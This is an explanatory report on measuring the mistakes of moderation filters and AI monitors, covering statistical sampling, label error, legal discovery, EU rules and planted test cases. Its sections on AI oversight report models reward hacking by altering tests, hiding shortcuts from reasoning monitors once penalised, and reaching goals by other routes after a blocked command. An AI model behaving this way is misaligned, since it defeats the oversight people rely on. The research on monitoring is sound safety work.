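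Some evidence suggests that targeting also works outside this simulation. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) argues that people pay less attention to each case when they have to review every one, and cites a 2025 study in which targeted escalation raised detection by about 15%. A relative gain of that size would raise the detection rate of reviewers as unreliable as Anthropic's testers only from 13.6% to about 16%, so they would still miss most dangerous commands.

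How much review a system needs also depends on how well it identifies its own doubtful answers. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To make both 76% reliable, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's. A company that chose between them on accuracy alone could end up with about a third more review work than it needed.

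Anthropic found further support for relying less on people when it studied real coding sessions that its safety system had flagged in May and June 2026. A model graded the harm in each session and how clearly the user had asked for it. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. The comparison also leaves out any harm that the safety system missed, which might be more common in auto mode if auto mode and the safety system tend to miss the same things.

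*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends limiting how many cases each overseer receives, routing cases by risk and keeping some decisions for people. These recommendations fit the evidence on attention, but they leave a company to decide how much of its limited human review to use on cases that no monitor flags as risky. If it reviews none of them, its reviewers may judge the cases in their queue very well while the monitor keeps making the same mistake with high confidence.

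### When the evidence disappears from the record

A company that worries about its monitor can at least keep the records and have someone read them later, but this works only if the records contain the evidence. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and that reasoning is often a monitor's best clue. In OpenAI's experiments, a monitor that read a model's reasoning caught cheating on programming tasks far more effectively than one that saw only the model's actions and outputs.

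The cheating in these experiments is called reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training without doing the task properly. For example, a model might change a test so that broken code passes. If the model first writes "I'll just change the test," a monitor can easily spot the problem.

*CoT Monitoring* reports that gently penalising the model during training whenever it wrote something like this produced models that were more capable and better behaved. With stronger pressure, the signs of intent disappeared from the written reasoning, but the cheating continued.

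Google found a similar result in a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give this as an example of why Google doesn't penalise its models' written reasoning. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

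During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, but features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions. A monitor that looked for those words would have made the model appear to be improving. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 26% more at the end. It would have mentioned 89 of the first 100 and 80 of the later 126. Someone who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would have seen a fall of about a tenth, while the number of unmentioned ones had risen from 11 to 46. (The 26% describes features of the solutions, so the real number of shortcuts may have changed by a different amount.)

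In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. The penalty therefore probably caused the change, though one small run isn't enough to estimate how large the effect would be in a model that people use.

A moderation company that deletes posts without looking at them can change its policy and start keeping copies. But even if Google kept every word this model wrote, no reviewer could recover the missing explanations, because the model never wrote them.

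Some evidence survived, since Google could still find signs of the shortcuts in the solutions. A reviewer who suspects that a model has tampered with a test can look at the test. The loss matters more when the action looks ordinary and only the reason for it is worrying. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports on research suggesting that monitoring can fail when a model's reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. For example, an agent might use the same command to send a file to a colleague whether the user wanted it to or the agent had misunderstood who was allowed to see the file.

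Training on a model's reasoning doesn't always have such a clear effect. OpenAI found that it had accidentally graded several models' reasoning during training, but its analyses showed no clear loss in how well monitors could read that reasoning. It couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it still tries to avoid grading reasoning. The amount of training pressure probably matters, as it did in OpenAI's earlier experiments, and nobody seems to know how much is safe.

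### How AI oversight differs from moderation

Apart from the loss of written reasoning, most of these problems also occur in content moderation, where people also learn little about behaviour they never see. When auto mode blocks a dangerous command, Claude usually finds another way to do the task. The user gets a finished program and may not realise that Claude had tried to delete something important. At Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, about one session in ten includes at least one block.

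AI companies have some advantages over moderation companies because they control the system that produces the outputs. They can save an agent's whole run and run a new monitor on it a year later. If the new monitor flags a step that the old one allowed, a person can review just that step. The company can also restart the agent from the same point to see whether it repeats the mistake. A moderation company can rerun a filter on old posts if it kept them, but it can't put an abuser back in the same situation.

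Replaying an agent may not reproduce exactly what it did, because the websites and databases it used may have changed and the same model can give slightly different answers to the same input. Turan found small differences between runs even with the setting meant to remove randomness. An engineer might need many replays to find a mistake an agent makes once in 1,000 attempts.

Companies can also produce bad outputs on purpose. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions to test auto mode, and Anthropic used some of them to strengthen the classifier. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across those attacks and a separate set that Anthropic had not seen. Nobody had to wait for a real disaster, and the material showed no victims. Making artificial child sexual abuse images would be illegal and harmful, so moderation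 companies have to test their filters on real material.

Artificial failures may be easier to catch than real ones. Auto mode's classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data but 17% of the 52 real overeager actions. The two sets contain different kinds of behaviour, which could explain some of the gap. But engineers can only write test cases for problems they have thought of, and a monitor built by the same engineers may catch those problems best. The confusion over what a user had agreed to came from real sessions.

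When a company finds a mistake, it can often correct it by retraining the agent, which a platform can't do with its users. But an undiscovered mistake is more dangerous in an agent, since every copy of the model may repeat it for every customer.

Replays would not fully solve the problem Google described. If engineers reran the model from the end of that training, its explanations would probably omit many of its shortcuts again. Engineers could instead run a copy saved before the penalty took effect. Its explanations would include more shortcuts, but they would describe the earlier copy's behavior and might not apply to the later model.

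## How can the removed items be sampled so that errors show?

A company can find its filter's mistakes by having people check some of the items nobody has looked at. It needs an audit sample, chosen at random with known probabilities, to estimate how many errors the whole pile contains. It also needs separate samples of removed and allowed items, because a filter may rarely remove harmless posts but miss many violations, or the reverse.

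### Checking 400 removals

In the example of a million items, the filter removed 7,000, of which 300 were harmless. If reviewers check 400 of the 7,000 at random, they should find about 17 harmless ones. For an observed error rate p in a sample of n items, the usual 95% range is

p ± 1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n]

Finding 17 errors in a sample of 400 gives an error rate of 4.3%, give or take 2 points, which means between about 160 and 440 of all the removed items were removed wrongly. One reviewer could check the sample in a day. A filter that removed seven million items would need a sample of about the same size, because the estimate's precision depends far more on the number of items checked than on the number removed.

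The company has to keep copies of removed items until it has drawn the sample. It should mix the sampled items into the ordinary queue without telling reviewers that the filter removed them, since reviewers tend to agree with a machine's rating. The posts can stay down during the audit, so users aren't exposed to them.

Sampling may be the only way to find mistakes among some of the most serious removals, because users can't appeal them. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* says that Meta allows appeals against removals for child endangerment "unless there are extreme safety concerns".

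Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that people label samples of the content Meta has acted on, including removals, and that Meta reports the share that broke the rules with a 95% range. Two people may review the same item, and if they disagree, a third decides. Meta first published the results in December 2025, when about one removal in ten was a mistake, according to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) shows that by the middle of 2026, about 91% of removals on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct.

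Instagram's figure had been just over 87% in the third quarter of 2025, so its share of wrongful removals fell by more than a third while Meta was using language models for more of the work. That is some evidence that a company can automate more without making more mistakes. But the figures combine removals by people and by software under many different rules, so they don't show how often the filter is wrong when it acts alone, or how often it is wrong about extreme content.

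An average over several months can also hide a short failure. A bug more than doubled the number of wrongful removals for a very brief period in late 2025, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). A company that samples 400 removals once a quarter could easily miss such a period, while one that samples 50 a day would be more likely to notice it.

Meta estimates the number of mistakes separately for each type of harm. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that this is because Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of spam items a quarter but fewer than ten million under its rules on violence and incitement. Suppose that 5% of 300 million spam removals are wrong, and 20% of eight million violence removals. That makes 15 million mistakes about spam and 1.6 million about violence. The combined error rate is 5.4%, which, applied to the violence removals, would suggest only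 about 430,000 mistakes.

When Meta has too few samples for a category, it uses the error rate of the next broader category. This is reasonable for estimating a total, but the categories with too few samples are likely to be the rare ones. The estimated error rate for a rare kind of extreme content in a small language might therefore be based mostly on other content.

### Looking for what the filter missed

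Sampling works much less well on the allowed pile because violations there are rare. Of the example's 983,000 allowed items, 800 break the rules and five are extreme. If reviewers check 3,000 at random, they should find two or three violations, and there is a 98.5% chance that they will miss all five extreme items.

A random sample with no extreme items doesn't show that the whole pile is free of them. If a share p of the pile is extreme, the chance that 3,000 random items include no extreme ones is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%, so the company can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.1%. A pile this size could still contain nearly 1,000 extreme items. In general, after finding none in n items, the 95% upper limit on the rate is approximately 3/n.

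Enlarging the sample only slowly improves the chance of finding rare errors. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the five extreme items, reviewers would have to check about 443,000 items, or 45% of the pile. Estimating the rate of ordinary violations takes fewer checks but is still slow. Wei and colleagues calculate that measuring a prevalence of 0.1% to within a fifth of its true value takes about 96,000 labels, which would take one reviewer 240 days at 400 items a day.

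The company can do better by using the filter's scores to divide the pile. Suppose that 10,000 of the allowed items have relatively high scores and contain 600 of the violations, while the other 973,000 contain 200. Reviewers check 1,500 from each group:

| Group | Items | Violations | Expected finds in 1,500 | Items that each sampled item represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher scores | 10,000 | 600 | 90 | 6.7 |
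| Lower scores | 973,000 | 200 | 0.3 | 649 |

This is a stratified sample. To estimate the total number of violations, the company multiplies the number found in each group by the number of items each sampled item represents, then adds the results. The 90 violations found in the higher group give an estimate of 600. Reviewers have a 73% chance of finding none in the lower group, in which case the total estimate stays at 600, which is 200 too low. If they find one there, the estimate rises by about 650, to 1,250.

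The estimate is correct on average over many samples, but the estimate from any single sample will probably be too low or much too high. A manager who sees it double from one month to the next might conclude that the filter had failed, when reviewers had only found one more item. Combining several months would make the estimate steadier, but managers would notice real changes later.

Even so, dividing the pile is worthwhile. The estimate's typical error (its standard error) is about 365 violations, compared with 510 for 3,000 items drawn from the whole pile. An equal split isn't the best one, though. Wei and colleagues give the standard formula for dividing a sample of n items among groups:

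sample from group h = n × N_h σ_h / (sum of N σ over all groups)

Here N_h is the number of items in group h, and σ_h is the standard deviation of their labels, which is largest when half the items break the rules. In the example, the formula assigns about 2,560 of the 3,000 checks to the lower-scoring group and reduces the typical error to about 300. Violations are rare in that group, but it is so large that it contributes most of the uncertainty.

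The company doesn't know these standard deviations beforehand, so Wei and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample from each group to estimate them. In their simulations, the best designs needed about half as many labels as simple random sampling. On six Reddit forums, dividing comments by score saved between 15% and 42% of the labels needed to estimate how many visible comments were personal attacks. A poor classifier saves fewer labels but doesn't bias the estimate, because people still decide the final label for every sampled comment.

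### Pinterest's daily sample

Instead of dividing content into a few groups, a company can give every item its own chance of selection. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest has done this every day for more than a year. Their system favours items that many people saw and that the company's safety models rated as risky. It then corrects for having favoured them:

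estimated prevalence = Σ(views × label ÷ chance) / Σ(views ÷ chance)

The sums cover the sampled items. An item's label is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and its "chance" is the probability that a single draw would pick it. The result is the share of views that went to violating content.

In Pinterest's usual setting, an item's chance of being sampled is roughly proportional to its views multiplied by its risk score. The formula divides by that chance, which cancels out the views, so each sampled item counts in proportion to 1 divided by its score. An item with a score of 0.01 counts 90 times as much as one with a score of 0.9. This is the same problem as the single find that adds 650 to the estimate, except that here the weight varies continuously with the score.

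Favouring risky items raised the share of violations in Pinterest's samples by a factor of 6 to 11, compared with sampling by views alone. In a simulation, this approach narrowed the range of uncertainty by about 46%. But when Dobi and colleagues favoured risky items more strongly, by raising the score to the fourth power, the range became 2.9 times as wide as in the usual setting. About a fifth of the sampled items were then violations, but the estimate depended heavily on the few low-risk items in the sample.

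If a risk score becomes less accurate, the estimate becomes less precise but stays unbiased, as long as every item keeps some chance of selection. With a badly degraded score, the simulated range widened by 63%, and the average estimate hardly moved. This is useful when abusers keep changing their methods. Pinterest assigns a typical score to content that has none, so new posts can still enter the sample.

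Pinterest's prevalence figures, like Facebook's, cover only content that somebody has viewed, so they can't show whether the filter is deleting war footage by mistake before anyone sees it.

Counting views also gives little weight to harm that few people see. Facebook (2019) defends this method by comparing it to testing air for pollution, and says a post seen a million times should be a million times more likely to enter the sample. That makes sense for nudity in a popular video, but a death threat in a private message may have only one viewer, and footage of child abuse may circulate among a few dozen people who will never report it. A company that wants to find such material needs a separate sample that doesn't depend on views.

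### When the labels are wrong

Pinterest samples between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day for a typical policy, far too many for people to label. A language model labels them, while people check a random subsample of its labels and maintain a gold set. Even a very accurate labeller can badly distort an estimate of something rare.

Let p be the true prevalence. As before, H is the share of violations that a labeller catches, and F is the share of harmless items it wrongly flags. The measured prevalence, m, is then

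m = H × p + F × (1 − p)

Suppose that 0.1% of a million views go to violating content, and that the model catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless content. It will correctly flag 900 of the 1,000 violating views and wrongly flag 999 of the others. More than half of the flagged views are harmless, and the measured prevalence is 0.19%, nearly double the true figure. The 100 missed violations affect this estimate much less than the false flags do.

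If the company knows H and F, it can work backwards to the true prevalence:

p = (m − F) / (H − F)

In this case, the formula gives (0.19% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%), or 0.1%, which is correct. But the company has to estimate F, and this is hard when F is small. If people check 3,000 harmless items, they should find about three that the model wrongly flagged, but could easily find one or six. Finding one would give a corrected prevalence of 0.17%, while finding six would give a negative prevalence, which is impossible.

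Dobi and colleagues therefore usually report the uncorrected figure and watch the error rates. They apply the correction when F exceeds about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the model's labels start to differ too much from people's. They add that most of the model's false positives are borderline cases, so an inflated figure still reflects content that some users would dislike. That is less reassuring for extreme content, where a company needs to know whether it has found a real threat or a tasteless joke.

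People make these mistakes too. If a reviewer wrongly flags just 1% of harmless items, a random sample of 3,000 allowed items will produce about 30 false positives and the two or three real violations. A second reviewer could remove most of the false positives by checking only the flagged items, which would take less than an hour.

Few removed items are harmless, so mislabeling violations as harmless distorts the estimate of the filter's error rate most. The sample of 400 contains about 383 violations. If reviewers mislabel 2% of them, they will report about eight extra filter errors, and the filter's apparent error rate will rise from 4.3% to 6.2%.

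Missed violations matter more when the reviewers are bad at spotting them. In the earlier example of AI monitoring, a monitor rated a million actions as safe, and about 1,000 of them were harmful. A random sample of 3,000 would include about three harmful ones. If the reviewers caught only 13.6%, like the testers in Anthropic's coding study, they would have a 66% chance of finding none. The company would need to test its reviewers on known dangerous actions before it could be reassured by a sample in which they found nothing harmful.

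Pinterest's results suggest that combining several opinions helps. In two policy areas, a majority vote of three human reviewers scored about three percentage points higher than a single reviewer on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. A majority vote of three language models scored 1.8 points below the single reviewer in one area and 0.6 points below in the other. Individual models varied much more, and one caught 14 percentage points fewer violations than a single reviewer. Voting can't correct mistakes that all three models share, which is one reason to keep a random human check.

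### Facebook's upper limits

In 2020, Facebook took a different approach to rare violations and reported an upper limit on how common they were. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2020) estimates that less than 0.05% of views were of terrorist propaganda, and gives the same limit for suicide and self-injury, drug sales and firearm sales. Reporting a limit avoids claiming more precision than a small sample supports, but this one would still hold if nearly half a million of every billion views were of terrorist propaganda.

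Torabi, Arora and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks*, explain how the company calculated such limits. For each policy, people labelled about 1,000 items a day from what remained after the filter had removed the most obvious violations. On many days, they found no examples of the rarest violations. The company's earlier method, bootstrapping, repeatedly drew new samples from the existing labels. If those labels included no violations, neither did the new samples, making the problem appear not to exist.

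The replacement divides items into groups by score and begins as if people had already labelled one violation and one harmless item, shared equally among the groups. Finding no violations in a group then lowers its estimate but never takes it to zero. In the example with two groups, each would start with half a violation. If people labelled 1,500 items from the lower-scoring group and found them all harmless, the method would estimate about 320 violations there instead of none, compared with a true number of 200.

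Torabi and colleagues combined up to 30 days of labels, or about 30,000 for each policy. In a test based on real scores and a true prevalence of 0.03%, the 95% range was still about 0.04 percentage points wide, wider than the prevalence itself. The method shows the uncertainty but can't make up for violations that nobody has found.

Meta's more recent prevalence figures present another difficulty because they change for several reasons. Its estimate for violent and graphic content on Facebook rose in the third quarter of 2025, largely because Meta had changed how it trained the people who label samples. The estimate fell from about 0.19% to 0.15% the next quarter, after Meta adjusted its detection software. By the second quarter of 2026 it was above 0.20%, which Meta attributes to world events.

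Meta has also begun to use AI to help measure prevalence, which could shift the figures again. A company can check whether a change in the figures comes from the content or from how it is labelled by having its current labellers judge old samples again. If they find more violations than the earlier labellers did, the labelling standard has changed. Pinterest relabels past samples from time to time for this reason.

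### The documents that lawyers never read

Lawyers faced the same problem when they began using software to search for evidence. In American lawsuits, each side has to hand over the relevant documents it holds, which can mean searching millions of emails. In 2012 a federal judge in New York, Andrew Peck, approved a plan in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* for software to search about three million emails. Lawyers would then read a random sample of 2,399 emails the software had discarded, to see whether it had missed anything relevant.

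The discarded emails correspond to the allowed pile, since the software had classified them as irrelevant. The zero-finds limit applies to them too. If the lawyers had found no relevant emails in their sample, a discarded pile of three million could still have contained about 3,750 relevant ones.

Lawyers use the term "elusion rate" for the share of discarded documents that are relevant. This rate can be low even when a filter misses most of what it should catch. In the moderation example, 0.08% of allowed items break the rules, and the filter has let through 8% of all violations. If only 1,000 of the million items had broken the rules, the same 0.08% would mean that the filter had let through 80% of them.

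The content of the documents the software missed also matters. Missing fifty routine emails about meeting times may change nothing, but missing one that admits the fraud could decide the case. Reviewers who audit a filter should likewise record what each missed item was, instead of reporting only a rate.

In a lawsuit, the opposing lawyers have every reason to challenge a poor search and can ask the judge to order a better one, but moderation has no such safeguard. Outsiders can still check the posts that a platform allows. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* describes how the group sampled posts on six platforms, giving more weight to widely seen ones, and had professional fact-checkers label them. But outsiders can't sample posts that a platform has already removed unless the company or a court gives them access.

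### Many machine labels and a few human ones

A company can also have a second model relabel a whole pile, and use a small human sample to correct the result. Survey statisticians have long used this idea, and in 2023 Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published a general version called prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form,

corrected rate = model's rate for the whole pile + (human rate − model's rate) in the human sample

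Suppose a second model examines all 7,000 removed items and labels 374 of them, or 5.3%, harmless. It is right about 240 and wrong about 134, and it misses 60 other harmless items. In a random sample of 400 removed items, people find 17 harmless items, while the model labeled 21 harmless, so its rate is one percentage point too high. Subtracting that point gives a corrected rate of 4.3%.

The correction narrows the range from about 2 points either side to about 1.6, which would otherwise take nearly 600 human labels. The estimate is right on average even if the second model is poor, provided the human labels are correct and the sample is random. But the correction doesn't help if the company uses the original filter again, because it would classify all 7,000 items as violations.

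A second model can also help reviewers choose which removed items to check. If they check all 374 items that it labels harmless, they will find 240 wrongful removals, which the company can reverse at once. They can then check a random 400 of the other 6,626 to estimate how many wrongful removals both models got wrong. This takes 774 checks and gives an estimate of 300 wrongful removals in total, give or take about 60. A simple random sample of 774 would give the same estimate, give or take about 95, and would find only about 33 posts to restore.

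Without the random 400, the company would learn nothing about the 60 harmless items that both models called violations. Those could include the most worrying errors, such as a kind of war footage that every model mistakes for terrorist propaganda. Wei and colleagues make the same point about regulation, arguing that estimates based only on classifiers are biased because classifiers make mistakes too.

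### Giving more weight to severe mistakes

A simple error rate counts a missed insult the same as a missed case of child abuse. A company could instead count an extreme item as, say, 100 ordinary ones. The example's allowed pile would then have a severity score of 795 + (5 × 100), or 1,295, and its five extreme items would make up more than a third of the total. Halevy and colleagues note that such a measure needs a severity rating for every type of violation, and those ratings depend on reviewers whose sense of severity may have drifted.

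Weighting makes the estimate more meaningful but less stable. With 1,500 checks in the lower-scoring group, finding one extreme item would add 649 × 100, or nearly 65,000, to the estimate, when the true score is 1,295. So besides changing the weights after drawing the sample, the company has to check more items where extreme ones are likely, perhaps by using a separate model that scores possible severity and not just the chance of a violation.

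The same is true of wrongful removals. Suppose the filter removed 490 items under its rules on extreme content, and 20 of them were harmless. A random sample of 400 from all 7,000 removals would include about 28 of the 490, perhaps one of them harmless. One wrongful removal in 28 is consistent with an error rate from 0.1% to 18%. Reviewers would have to check about 210 of the 490 to measure the rate to within 2 percentage points.

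This would be worth doing if a mistake could lead to a police investigation. Someone who loses an account over a holiday photograph may get it back, but a false report of child abuse can do lasting damage. The drawback is that about 200 of those 210 items would be genuinely extreme.

### What European law requires

EU law now requires platforms to publish some of these figures. The Digital Services Act originally let platforms decide how to measure accuracy, but they had to start collecting data for standard templates on 1 July 2025, according to the European Commission's *Implementing Regulation laying down templates concerning the transparency reporting obligations*. The first reports were due in February 2026, and the largest platforms must publish them twice a year, according to the Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026).

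The new reports must give accuracy, precision and recall, overall and for each language. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) finds that many platforms didn't provide the figures by language. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked none of their statements of reasons (the notices that explain individual decisions) as fully automated. Outsiders therefore can't use those notices to identify the removals that no person looked at.

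Requiring all three measures is better than requiring accuracy alone. Wei and colleagues built a simple keyword filter for news comments that was nearly 95% accurate. But it found only a third of the toxic comments, and 42% of its removals were wrong.

Measuring recall takes far more labelling than measuring precision. To measure precision, a platform could check 400 removals in each of the EU's 24 official languages in 24 working days. Measuring recall also requires sampling allowed items, and estimating a prevalence of 0.1% to within a fifth of its value takes about 96,000 labels. Doing that in 24 languages would take about 5,800 working days, though stratified sampling might halve that. Most platforms will probably use models for much of this labelling, so regulators would also need to know the models' error rates to interpret the results.

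Estimating recall also requires checking removed items. On Reddit's legal advice forum, Wei and colleagues estimated that moderators removed 84% of personal attacks, but they had incomplete records of removed comments and had to assume that every removed comment was a personal attack. Many were probably off topic instead. If only a fifth had been personal attacks, the figure would have been about 50%.

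### How much extreme content would auditors see?

These designs differ greatly in how much extreme content people have to look at:

| What people check | Items | Extreme items among them |
|---|---|---|
| Random removals | 400 | about 27 |
| Removals under the rules on extreme content | 210 | about 200 |
| Random allowed items | 3,000 | almost certainly none |
| Allowed items, half from each score group | 3,000 | usually none or one |
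| Everything the filter flags, for comparison | 17,000 | 495 |

A sample of 400 removals is a modest addition for a whole team. In the example, 25 reviewers clear the queue in one day and see 25 extreme items, or one each. Adding the 400 removals and one more reviewer would raise that to two each, compared with twelve if people confirmed everything. A single auditor who checked the whole sample would see 27 in a day.

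A company can reduce this exposure without weakening the audit. Many extreme removals are copies, so reviewers can check one copy of each image and apply the decision to the rest. If 300 of the 470 extreme removals were copies of 40 known images, this would spare people up to 260 viewings in a complete check. Checking each image once would also catch a harmless photograph on the banned list more reliably than sampling individual posts. For new images, auditors could start with a blurred view and lift the blur with a mouse, as reviewers can.

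The sample of 400 is large enough to estimate the filter's overall error rate, but it is a weak way to learn how abusers work. In the earlier example, a new trick appears in 20 of the 500 extreme items, and about 19 of the 20 would be in the removed pile. A random sample of 400 would have a one-in-three chance of including none of them, and only about a 30% chance of including the two or more that might reveal a pattern.

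Repeating the audit would help if the same people did it each time and kept notes. After sampling five similar batches, they would probably have seen about five examples. Whenever a sampled item contained an unfamiliar phrase or link, they could also search the other removed items for it, which would find 18 more examples within minutes. The company would need to give auditors the time and tools to do this, and to reward them for more than the number of items they finish.

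Most items in a random sample will be familiar, so random sampling isn't the best way to choose items for learning. A company could add 50 removed items that a model flags as unlike anything reviewers have seen recently. The filter probably gets unusual items wrong most often, so the company should leave these 50 out of its error estimate unless it knows each item's chance of selection. If 10 of the 50 were harmless and the company added them to the 17 harmless items in the random sample, its estimated error rate would rise from 4.3% to 6%, even though the filter had not changed.

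## Can planted cases and required practice keep reviewers competent?

People who audit removed items get some practice with extreme content, but nobody knows the right answers beforehand, so when a reviewer disagrees with the filter, the company has to work out which of them was wrong. It can avoid this by planting cases, which means adding items with known answers to a reviewer's ordinary work. The company can then count the violations each reviewer misses and point out mistakes immediately.

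Planted cases can measure a reviewer's skill without improving it. There is good evidence from airports that planted cases measure skill. The evidence that they improve it comes mostly from laboratory experiments, which used far more planted cases than a moderation company could reasonably show its reviewers.

### False threats in real bags

Because airport screeners hardly ever see a real bomb, many airports show them fake ones. Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon to the X-ray of a passenger's bag while a screener inspects it. When the screener reports a threat, the system reveals whether it projected one. If it did, the screener checks the bag again without the added image. If it didn't, staff search the bag.

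In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million projected threat images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The airport added these images to the X-rays of 2.9% of bags. EU rules require extra training for screeners who detect too few, so it matters whether a low score reflects poor skill or a run of difficult images.

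Psychologists use reliability to mean the share of the differences between people's scores that comes from real differences between them. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has reliability

k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

The airport's data fitted this formula well. On average, a screener needed about 125 projected threats in half a year for a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for rough comparisons between groups. A screener needed about 214 for a reliability of 0.8, the recommended minimum when a low score has consequences for the screener.

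If moderators' scores vary as much as screeners' do, one planted case per working day would be enough for a rough score every six months. In the example of a million items, planting extreme cases at that rate would raise a reviewer's exposure from one extreme item a day to two. Planting them at the airport's rate of 2.9% would add about twelve a day, roughly as many as if people confirmed everything the filter flags.

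Buser and colleagues also compared the projection scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners caught 79% of these items. A screener whose projection score was one standard deviation above average had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test, which would raise an average success rate of 79% to about 85%. The scores therefore give some indication of how well screeners detect real threats, though screeners detected a larger share of the projected ones.

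Screeners' average score rose over the four years, but they may not have become more skilled. They could have learned to recognise the images, since the airport had to replace only some of them each year. The system also recorded no usable data on false alarms, so screeners might simply have become more willing to press the button.

Scores can also show when people need a break. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss security research centre, describes a study in which screeners' detection of projected threats began to fall after ten minutes when they were busy. But GAO, the US government's audit office, found that American airports had failed to send complete projection results to the national database, which limited the security agency's use of them to improve training. The agency issued new procedures in October 2016.

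### More detections or more suspicion?

People miss more targets when targets are rare, so planting extra ones might help them find the real ones. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested this in 2007 with simulated baggage, as Chen and Howe (2016) describe in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Volunteers searched 1,000 bags without feedback, and 2% of the bags contained a target. Ten times, the researchers interrupted them with a burst of 40 bags, half of which contained a target, and gave feedback during the burst. With these bursts, volunteers found as large a share of the targets among the 1,000 bags as they did when half the bags contained one.

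They also raised more false alarms, because the bursts had lowered their criterion without improving their d′.

The difference matters for the review queue. Take a cautious reviewer with a d′ of 2, who escalates 15 of the example's 25 extreme items. The table compares two ways to raise that number to 21:

| | Extreme items escalated (of 25) | Other items escalated (of 9,975) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 15 | 400 |
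| Criterion falls from 0.75 to 0 | 21 | 1,600 |
| d′ rises from 2 to 2.75 | 21 | 400 |

The lower criterion finds six more extreme items but adds about 200 false alarms for each one. A specialist who checks 400 items a day would need three more days to clear them all. A company might well accept the extra work, but it could perhaps get the same result more cheaply by telling reviewers to escalate whenever they are in doubt.

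Chen and Howe cite two studies in which bursts raised sensitivity (d′) as well as lowering the criterion. One studied people who screen cells for cervical cancer, and the other studied baggage screeners. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes the baggage study. Newly trained screeners looked at five sets of bags, and only the fourth contained many weapons. They detected more in that set, and some of the improvement carried over to the fifth.

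It is less clear how long the effect lasts. Caruso and colleagues say the lower criterion persists through later blocks of rare targets, while Chen and Howe say the effect fades within a few dozen items. If Chen and Howe are right, a moderator who handles 50 items an hour could lose the benefit of a morning burst within the hour.

### Planted cases scattered through the work

A company could instead scatter planted cases through the day. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls. One in ten of the 250 ordinary displays contained a T. Some students also got 50 extra displays, each with a T, scattered among the others and followed by feedback. The rest got 50 extra displays in a single burst, half of them with a T. Both groups found more of the ordinary Ts than they did without the extra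 displays, and neither method was clearly better.

In further experiments, people mostly improved at finding whatever the researchers had planted. In one, 81 students looked for either a T or an O, and one of the two letters appeared in 80% of the planted displays. Students' detection rate rose from 70.5% to 78.9% for that letter and from 66.9% to 69.9% for the other, though the smaller rise could be chance. In another experiment, students got no better at finding a letter that the researchers never planted.

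Eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often in the planted displays, which may explain the result. Wolfe's group had similarly found that frequent water bottles in baggage did not help people find rare guns. Moderators who see planted torture videos might therefore get better at noticing torture but not grooming. But letters are much simpler than posts, and people might learn a broader category, such as threats of violence, from varied examples.

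Becker and colleagues think planted cases improved sensitivity, because hits rose and false alarms didn't. However, students raised too few false alarms for the researchers to calculate d′. In the experiment with 81 students, overall detection rose from 68.7% to 74.4%. A lower criterion could explain the whole gain if false alarms had risen from 1% to about 1.5%, which is less than one extra false alarm per student and hard to detect. In the review queue, the same change would produce about 55 more false alarms, with one or two additional extreme items caught.

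The students also improved when planted displays came without feedback, so seeing more targets seems to matter more than getting feedback. Feedback still appeared to help with the letter that the researchers planted less often, and Becker and colleagues recommend giving it.

### Planted cases or a second reader?

The Australian state of Victoria has two radiologists read each mammogram and a third settle disagreements. Chen and Howe tested whether it would be better for one person to read each image and to spend the time saved on images with planted tumours. Their participants, who were young adults rather than radiologists, looked for a faint letter on a noisy background in one experiment and a fuzzy disc resembling a tumour in the other.

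The planted cases raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%, and participants knew that some cases were planted. In the experiment with discs, people who saw planted cases found more targets but also raised more false alarms, and their sensitivity was about the same as with two readers. The experiment with letters gave only weak evidence of better sensitivity. Chen and Howe concluded that they could not recommend a clinical trial.

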